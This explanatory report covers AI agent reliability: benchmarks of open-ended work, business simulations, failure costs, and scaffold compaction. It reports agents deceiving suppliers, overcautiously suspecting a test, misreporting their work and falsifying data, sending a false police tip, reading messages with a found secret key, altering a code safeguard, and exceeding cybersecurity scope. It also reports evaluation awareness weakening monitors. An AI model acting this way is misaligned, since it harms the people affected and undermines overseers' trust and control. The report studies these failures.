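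Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts were more incoherent than the shorter half, although about as many succeeded.

The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the pattern might instead come from the questions, because a long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can. This explanation fits multiple-choice questions better than software repairs. But a run may also be long because something unusual went wrong early, so neither comparison shows that length itself causes the inconsistency. The comparisons also don't show that an agent becomes more erratic as a single run goes on.

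The findings on model size are weaker. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose slightly. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM argues that the paper gives too much weight to the cases where larger models did worse, since coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most experiments. RobertM also objects to drawing conclusions about dangerous AI from a ratio, because a model with almost no error of either kind could still score as highly incoherent.

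The research team agreed in a reply that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, defended simple, measurable definitions and said that having a model with very little bias would be a much better position to be in. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes the more practical criticism that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. For instance, a failed lookup and a bad early guess could both add to the variance but would need different repairs.

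Variance is easy to reduce when a model only has to answer a question, because its answers can be averaged. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers, and variance fell in proportion to the number averaged. An agent often can't repeat an action in this way, because it can't take back an email or a payment.

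## How do agents fare on open-ended work?

Agents do much worse on open-ended work than on tasks that a program can score. In autumn 2026, the best agents completed about one in five freelance projects well enough for a paying client to accept. Most of their failures seem to come from limited skill or from misjudging what the work was for. Losing track of a long job, which ruined many early experiments, now looks like a smaller part of the problem.

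The leaderboards that Scale Labs publishes include several scores for Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's models from 2026:

| Work | Fable 5.1's score |
|---|---|
| Long software tasks (SWE-Bench Pro V2) | 99.1% |
| Writing tests for software | 67.0% |
| Answering questions about a large body of code | 60.0% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 56.7% |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% |

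The first score in the table comes from a test suite. The other kinds of work are harder to specify, and the agent does worse on all of them. But they also differ in difficulty and in the skills they need, so we can't tell from the table how much of the drop comes from open-endedness. The Princeton group's comparison of τ-bench with GAIA has the same problem. Grading the same piece of work in two ways is more informative.

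### The same code, graded twice

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real requests for changes to two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers, who write code and decide which changes to accept, had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each request, averaging 1.3 hours. The agent could not see the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions.

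The agent's code passed all of those tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Each had at least three of the five kinds of defect they looked for.

| Defect | In 11 submissions that failed the tests | In 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
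| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as brittle or wordy code | 64% | 50% |

Code that worked had nearly as many other defects as code that didn't. The agent could often do the programming, but left out much of what the maintainers would consider part of the job. Its work was still useful. METR roughly estimates that a person would need 26 minutes to finish each of the four submissions that passed, about a third of the time the maintainers took on an average request.

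Four working submissions is a very small sample. Even if half of all working submissions were good enough to merge, there would be a one in 16 chance that all four would fall short. A discussion of the result on the forum LessWrong, titled *METR Research Update*, included a warning not to take the exact numbers too seriously and a call for someone to repeat the experiment.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

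In a larger study from March 2026, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, four maintainers of three widely used Python projects reviewed 296 changes that agents had written. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that scores code by running tests.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes written by people, without telling them which changes those were. The projects had already accepted all 47, but the maintainers would now have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

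After this adjustment, the agents' scores were still on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, compared with 35 points without it. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The true gap may be larger, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the defect that all four working submissions had in 2025. It could also be smaller, because the maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human-written changes.

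The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting code that had passed the tests: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other parts of the project, or its quality was poor, meaning it was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. The maintainers accepted only a few more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many changes that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 wrote code of noticeably lower quality than Anthropic's models did.

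METR also calculated time horizons from the two sets of verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes based on test results and eight minutes based on maintainers' decisions. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length. Still, a sixfold difference could explain part of the much larger gap Naam reported between METR-style horizons and results on employees' everyday work.

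METR found only weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates were improving more slowly than test scores. When it counted only the models that led the field at their release, the difference in pace was too small to distinguish from chance. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and current agents may well do better.

Newer tests are meant to score agents on the maintainers' standards too. AI Beat (2026) describes FrontierCode, which the software company Cognition published in June 2026. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours preparing its tasks. They wrote a marking scheme for each task that covers six qualities, including correct behaviour and whether the change breaks something that used to work.

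### Did the agents know what the graders wanted?

One objection to these results is that human graders apply standards that nobody gave the agents. A maintainer may know that the project prefers short functions or a particular commenting style, while the agent sees only a description of the bug. A human contributor would also normally get feedback on a first attempt and submit a second, but the agents had only one.

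The reply is partly right. If maintainers reject a third of the changes their own projects once accepted, some of their objections must be matters of taste or reflect standards that have since changed. METR thinks better prompts could solve many of the problems, although it did not test this, and it does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code.

But agents also failed to meet requirements that no contributor needs to be told, that a repair should fix the fault and leave the rest of the program working. In the 2025 study, the projects also had clear public documentation, and METR had spent a few hours improving the agent's instructions, mainly those on testing its work and submitting it properly. All four working submissions still had too few tests.

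In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave agents tasks that its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research. It graded the agents' work by the standards it already used for staff. The best agents, running Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected their work or sent it back for revision on every task.

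A score of 65% may be further from success than it sounds. If an agent had an independent 65% chance of meeting each of a task's ten requirements, it would meet all ten about once in 74 attempts. Real requirements aren't independent, and some are much easier than others. Hong and colleagues say, for example, that agents could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

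Two of their examples show that clearer standards would not have been enough. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many samples of its house style and asked for a graphic, but the agent misjudged what a reader needs and produced an overcrowded chart. Epoch's designer made a simple one. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on several models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, without considering whether its own settings had caused them.

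Agents meet the standard for employees on some work. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, on more open-ended tasks, and none met the standard.

HiL-Bench, also on the Scale Labs leaderboards, measures whether agents notice when a request is missing information and ask a useful question about it. Meta's Muse Wonder leads with 79.7%, and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3%. So even strong agents sometimes guess what the person wanted instead of asking.

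### Freelance projects judged by people

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the widest test of open-ended work, tested agents on jobs that clients had already paid for, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement and drawing a floor plan. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, developed the index.

For the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, Scale Labs collected work from 358 verified freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, leaving out jobs that involve physical labour, talking with the client or waiting months for a result. It then narrowed 550 projects to 240 by checking that each was complete, professional and possible to reproduce. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the freelancer received and the work they delivered. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours.

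Three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it meets the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. This standard is demanding, because a real client might accept slightly worse work at a much lower price.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but at launch almost every project failed, and two people who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The figure therefore doesn't show how well evaluators agree about work that is nearly good enough.

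The best score has risen quickly:

| Time | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before the mid-2026 update | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 50 of the 240 projects (20.8%), and Opus 5.5 succeeded on one more. The two are effectively tied, because with so few projects, chance alone could move either score by about five percentage points.

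The rise reflects changes in how the agents were run as well as better models. At launch, each agent could spend at most $30 on a project. By mid-2026, the limit was $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Agents also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and, where they needed it, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent reviewed the work as a critical client would and sent it back for changes. The Center says this review improved results, but its published scores don't separate that improvement from the effect of the new models.

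### Why freelance projects fail

Scale Labs examined failed projects from the launch and found that 46% were of poor quality, with flaws such as childlike drawings or crude 3D models. About 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupt or unusable files, and 15% were inconsistent, such as a house that changed shape between two views. Some projects had more than one problem. Poor quality is mainly a failure of skill. An incomplete project could mean that the agent stopped too early or that it didn't know how to make the missing part.

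These shares are for agents from 2025. Examples from mid-2026 suggest that lack of skill was still the main obstacle, although the work had improved a lot. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a new stone. Fable 5's ring looked far better than earlier attempts, but the small prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. The Center for AI Safety judged that no client would accept any of the three Fable 5 projects it chose as examples.

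Another client wanted a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a rough, untextured 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was not based on the model. Someone who saw only the picture would have thought the job had gone well.

The same weakness makes it hard to replace human evaluators. The Center built an automatic judge, an agent that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the work. The Center tuned it to match human verdicts on older models, then tried it on two new ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. The Center says this is because a judge has to operate professional design software to find faults, and agents are still poor at that. The judge still ranked models in roughly the right order.

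When the Center grouped projects by how long they had taken a person, the agents' success rate stayed level or rose slightly with length. The agents had so few successes that a moderate decline might not show up in the data, but their success rate did not fall steeply as it did in METR's software tests. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, METR's curve with b at 0.8 predicts that it would succeed on 73% of 11.5-hour tasks, but it succeeded on 21% of freelance projects with that median length.

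An agent's success on a project depends more on the kind of work required than on how long the project takes. Current agents can finish in minutes some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe a short piece of music or test a video game as it runs.

The index also leaves out part of a freelancer's job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that an agent could do all the work of a profession. Real clients change their minds and forget to mention things, but they also answer questions and ask for revisions, which might help agents complete some of the projects they fail on the index.

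### Running a business for a year

Some experiments instead test whether an agent can pursue a broad goal for a long time. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock and sets prices. The score is the final bank balance, so a program can calculate it, but the agent has to work out for itself how to make money.

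Early agents often failed at this kind of test. In the original Vending-Bench, from early 2025, every model had some bad runs. Typically, an agent assumed that a delivery had arrived before it had, or forgot what it had ordered, then got sidetracked and rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the machine's ordinary $2 daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. These failures had no clear connection to when the context window filled up.

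The leading agents of 2026 usually stay in business. The balances below are averages over five or six runs, rounded to the nearest $100. The newer ones come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
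| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

Earnings still differ a good deal between runs of the same model. Andon Labs gives a spread of $1,074 for GPT-6 Astra, or 7% of its average, and $2,094 for Claude Opus 5, or 19%. Newer models don't always earn more. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5 and Opus 4.7. In four further games, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 ran machines at the same location, and GPT-6 Sol won three.

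An agent with a larger balance did not necessarily run the business as an owner would want. All three of those models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use in negotiations, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Their instructions were to make as much money as possible, and the score includes money gained through deception.

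Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the paper describing it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on Andon Labs' findings. When a supplier went out of business or a customer complained, the model suspected a trap. It placed small orders, missed bulk discounts, bargained weakly and finished twelfth.

Its suspicions were partly correct, because the simulation does include suppliers who cheat or go bankrupt. But its excessive caution cost it money, a failure of judgement by a model that scores highest on many other tests. The score is also hard to interpret, because an agent that believes it is in a test may behave quite differently when running a real shop.

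### Real shops and real customers

In the first phase of Project Vend, in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, while people filled the shelves.

According to Anthropic, the shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. It turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It also once said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie. That episode resembled the collapses in the simulation, but the agent recovered. Most of the losses instead came from the agent accommodating each customer without making sure the shop made a profit.

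The second phase, later in 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The agent got better tools, including a record of what each item had cost, and the business expanded to New York and London. A second agent acted as chief executive. Money-losing weeks became rare.

Anthropic found that fixed procedures helped more than the chief executive did. For example, the shopkeeper now had to check prices and delivery times before quoting a figure to a customer. This is some of the best evidence that better instructions can close part of the gap on open-ended work, but the model and tools changed along with the instructions, so it was not a controlled test.

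People could still talk the agents into bad ideas. Both agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that US law has banned trading onion futures since 1958. The procedures covered ordinary sales, but the agents had to use their own judgement when somebody suggested something new.

Andon Labs has since given agents more freedom in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where they devise their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. The public list of businesses includes a translation service, a shop for funeral programmes and a site called Santa Picked Up. Eight of those listed had made 11 sales between them and lost a total of $1,142, and none of the eight had made a profit.

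In the vending simulation, by contrast, agents turned $500 into more than $15,000. The simulated customers want a drink and have only one machine in front of them, whereas agents launching a website first have to find people who want what they sell. The agents may have chosen poor ideas, or marketed good ones badly. Many businesses that people start also sell very little at first, so we would need a comparison with human founders to tell how much of the loss is the agents' fault.

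## How harmful are the failures, and does the agent notice them?

Most agent failures do little harm, because people can undo nearly everything that agents currently do. The harmful ones are irreversible mistakes that nobody notices in time. OpenAI's newest agents misreport their work and exceed their instructions much less often than its agents from a few months earlier. They still do both sometimes, and they more often identify a task as a possible test, which makes the improvement harder to measure.

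### What a failure costs

Suppose two agents would each get one job in ten wrong if left alone. The first stops to ask a person about most of the jobs it would have got wrong, while the second always carries on and reports success. The first is much safer to use, and a simple formula shows how much that is worth:

expected cost of delegating a job = f × u × L + R

Here f is the failure rate, u is the share of failures that nobody notices in time, L is the loss from an unnoticed failure, and R is the cost of review. The formula leaves out the cost of repairing failures that somebody catches.

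The table applies it to two jobs, sorting photographs and paying a supplier. The agent fails 10% of the time at each. A sorting mistake can be reversed and wastes $5 of somebody's time, while a payment mistake permanently loses $10,000. A reviewer's time costs $1 a minute.

| Arrangement | Sorting photographs | Paying a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $0.50 | $1,000 |
| Three-minute review that catches 90% of failures | $3.05 | $103 |
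| Half-hour review that catches 99% of failures | $30 | $40 |
| No general review, but the agent asks before 90% of its failures | $0.46 | $100 |

In the last row, the agent also asks about 5% of the jobs it would have got right. A person spends three minutes on each question and always answers it correctly.

Checking the photographs costs more than the mistakes do, but even a half-hour check of the payments saves much more than it costs. The three-minute review is worthwhile when an unnoticed failure costs more than about $33. The agent that asks for help gives about the same protection as that review, but a person has to look at only 13.5% of the jobs.

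The warning also has to come early enough to prevent the harm. An agent that reports a wrong payment after sending it is being honest, but the money has already gone.

Irreversible actions are rare in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify a sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually test and review work before releasing it. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of 100 actions would still have a 55% chance of including at least one. They are probably concentrated in particular jobs, so some agents take them much more often than others.

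### Does the agent know that it has failed?

An agent's stated confidence is not yet a good guide to which jobs to check. The most accurate agent in the Princeton tests was barely more confident about its successes than about its failures.

Agents' reports on their own work are becoming more honest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on coding tasks chosen to induce misreporting, such as a model claiming to have checked something it had not. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a task needed a web search and the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. In another OpenAI test, the rate of misleading claims about what the model could do fell from 12.2% for Sol to 4.2% for Astra.

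OpenAI designed the coding test to provoke dishonesty and left out the instructions that normally discourage it, so the rates in everyday use should be lower. Astra also made fewer factual errors than Sol in conversations where users had reported mistakes by earlier models, but this doesn't show whether Astra admits when it doesn't know an answer.

Questioning an agent afterwards won't always expose a false report. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. It falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs where the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would do.

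Some evidence suggests that agents recognise uncertainty before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping work was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval before an action. These figures don't show whether it stopped at the right moments or asked about the decisions that mattered most.

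### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent can also do harm by taking steps that nobody authorised, even if it completes the task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that ran commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It calls most of this behaviour "persistence", which Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains as working around a restriction instead of stopping when a task can't be completed as given.

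In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip claiming it had seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions banned logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

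The police learned of the tip nearly 12 weeks later, when Anthropic told them. The tip did little harm because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Agents have overstepped more often in cybersecurity exercises. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs of an exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The rate of about one in five is therefore weak evidence of how often the model would overstep in ordinary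 use.

In September, Anthropic had also assessed earlier incidents from cybersecurity tests. The models never tried to hide what they had done, and in some cases they tried to stop. But when Anthropic edited one record to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack.

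### Do newer models overstep less?

GPT-6 Astra does much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on OpenAI's tests. In one test, OpenAI used some of the hardest problems from a cybersecurity benchmark and planted a forbidden shortcut outside the authorised target. Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol's rate was 55.4%. Astra solved only 1.3% of the problems legitimately and failed the rest without taking the shortcut. OpenAI's training had penalised cheating on other tasks, but the company says it did not build training tasks to match this test.

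Astra was less careful when the stakes were lower. When agents doing simulated office work met a barrier, such as a refused access request, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

Clear instructions can greatly reduce how often an agent attacks targets outside its task. The AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, but in only two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often asked for permission first (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%).

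As with the police tip, the instructions were incomplete. OpenAI says that overreach in coding work generally comes from eagerness to finish and from assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. Nobody can list every forbidden action in advance, especially for an open-ended task, so an agent also needs to recognise limits that a sensible person would take for granted.

OpenAI also measured harmful side effects in simulated email, browsing and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be done safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to get the user's approval, such as before a purchase.

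| Unwanted outcome | Sol | Sol with policy | Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy, under which the agent asks for a person's attention only when a mistake could do serious harm, cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths. It did not reduce Astra's disclosures of data, perhaps because an agent that doesn't realise it is disclosing something has no reason to ask.

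In a similar comparison on one simple scaffold, OpenAI reported misaligned outcomes in 2.4% of cases for Astra, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 22.0% for Sol. OpenAI chose tasks likely to produce such outcomes, and it was testing its own model against a competitor's.

### Serious overreach in everyday coding

To see how Astra might behave in ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex and had both Sol and Astra redo the final turn of each conversation. Another model simulated the tools, and an automated monitor rated the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

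Sol received 73 flags at severity 3, about one per 740 tasks, and Astra received 34, about one per 1,600. Neither received any at severity 4. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service's settings and used it to read messages without asking. In another case, Astra changed a safeguard that stopped unreviewed code from going live.

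A rate of one in 1,600 means that 99.94% of tasks had no serious flag. That is within the 99.9% to 99.999% range the Princeton group suggested for unattended, high-stakes work, but the simulation covered only one turn of each task. At this rate, a company whose agents completed 1,000 such turns a day would get about four serious flags a week, in addition to ordinary mistakes that involve no overreach.

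Less serious flags, which include overstated confidence and false claims of success, fell from 19.5% of tasks for Sol to 13.6% for Astra. Flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common.

### Can we trust the low rates?

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real work, or worse if it concludes that nothing around it is real and its actions can't hurt anyone. Astra's written reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model mentioned this, Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the suspicion stated in their reasoning doesn't explain the improvement.

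Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated far more often in Apollo Research's tests, in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, worries that its exercises could make Astra look more dangerous than it is, because Astra may attack outside targets only when it correctly recognises a simulation.

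OpenAI's monitor judged the coding tasks largely from the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain anything incriminating. Part of the fall in flags could therefore come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour. OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions would be visible without the reasoning, but that subtler misbehaviour can look like an honest mistake. Serious flags halved, which probably reflects a real improvement, though its exact size is uncertain.

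### How people supervise long runs

Most people don't leave agents alone for long. Anthropic found that Claude Code works for a median of about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Only about one stretch in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, though that cutoff had risen from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. The figures have probably risen since, because newer models can complete much longer tasks.

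Anthropic's own employees also intervened less often, from an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic thinks they stop approving every action and instead watch for trouble. This would make sense on a long run, since approving 200 actions at ten seconds each takes 33 minutes.

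Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. About a third of all interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's data can't show how many mistakes these users missed, which matters most for judging the downsides of delegating work to an agent.

Human involvement also seems to be lower on difficult work. Among customers' agents, people had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, and both figures are probably too high because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic argues against requiring approval for every action, which it expects to slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. Its evidence comes mainly from software, where people can run the code to see whether it works.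 In law, medicine and finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, and an unnoticed failure can do serious harm.

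## How does a scaffold keep a long run on course?

A scaffold keeps a long run on course by controlling what the model reads at each step and by storing plans, notes and finished work outside the context window. This helps with several failures that ruin long runs, such as losing sight of the goal or stopping too early. But each part of a scaffold can also cause failures. For example, when a scaffold summarises a long record to save space, the summary often leaves out rules the agent was supposed to follow.

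### The basic loop and its tools

The simplest common scaffold comes from *ReAct* (2022). It is the same loop as in the password repair, with the model reasoning before each action. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.agent*, the documentation for its testing software, describes a version that runs until the model submits an answer.

Nothing in that loop prevents an agent from submitting too early. Some scaffolds therefore respond to a message that contains no action by reminding the agent that it has plenty of time left and should take the next step. This reminder helps an agent that has stopped halfway, but it doesn't check whether the work is finished.

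A few long tool results can fill much of the context window, but a scaffold can delete old results to free up space. The scaffold in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) kept about 40,000 tokens of recent results and replaced older ones with a short placeholder. The agent could still see which tools it had called and with what inputs, so it could repeat a call if it needed the result again. Repeating a call doesn't work if a web page has changed since the first call, or if the tool allows only a few calls.

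Another remedy is to have the model write a short program that calls several tools and returns only the part that matters. AI Engineer's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026), an account of a talk by two Anthropic employees, describes this method. This approach keeps the record short, but a mistake in the program can waste all the calls at once. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a task with a limited number of queries, and in several runs the agent used up most of them with a script that didn't print the results, so it learned nothing from those queries.

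### Plans and to-do lists

Codex has a tool for writing and updating a plan, and both Codex and Claude Code instruct the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks. The list splits a request into separate items and reminds the agent which ones remain.

An agent can also follow its list too closely. METR describes a run in which Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan and realised only at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good. It submitted the solution anyway instead of trying another approach. METR suggests the model may be reluctant to reopen items it has already ticked off.

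### Compaction

Trimming results and keeping a list only delay when the record becomes too long. The scaffold then usually asks the model to summarise its work, discards the old record and continues from the summary. Salle and colleagues found that scaffolds usually do this when the context window is 90–95% full. *Slipstream* (2026) describes systems that do it much earlier, because models become less accurate as their input grows.

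In early versions of Codex, the user had to request compaction, and the model wrote an ordinary summary. Bolin explains that Codex now compacts automatically and that the shortened record includes an encrypted item meant to preserve the model's understanding of the conversation. Users can't read that item to check what was kept.

Salle and colleagues compared five compaction methods on three kinds of long task: reproducing research, rebuilding programs and training small models. Compacting earlier or later made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. None of the other methods, including one that also saved the full record to a file, did better than an ordinary summary.

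Some changes to compaction hurt one model but not another. When a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the research tasks fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6's didn't clearly change. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 on those tasks when the scaffold compacted at 160,000 tokens, compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 or more. The study covered only a few tasks, with two runs of each, but it suggests that developers should test compaction separately for each model.

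### What summaries leave out

Summaries can drop the task's rules, a serious problem that the scores don't show. The instructions for rebuilding a program contained three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the scaffold's prompt included an explicit instruction to keep such constraints, the first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing. The model writes each summary from the previous one, so a dropped rule doesn't come back.

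Across all compactions, Opus 4.6's summaries left out an average of 0.51 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. These omissions didn't cause agents to start cheating, since the cheating began before the first compaction.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The summaries kept 81% of them, but some kinds were much more likely to disappear:

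| Kind of instruction | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

An agent that forgets what it is building can often work it out from its files, but the files usually don't show what the user prohibited, such as changing the database. Forgetting a prohibition could therefore make an agent more dangerous without lowering its test score. An obvious precaution is to keep the user's instructions word for word and summarise only the rest.

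*KVMem* (2026) points out that no summary is guaranteed to keep everything the agent will need. Suppose two runs are identical except that one customer asked for delivery on Tuesday and the other on Thursday. If the summary leaves out the day, it will be the same for both runs, and the agent can't tell from it which day the customer chose. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) adds that summaries tend to drop exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions first.

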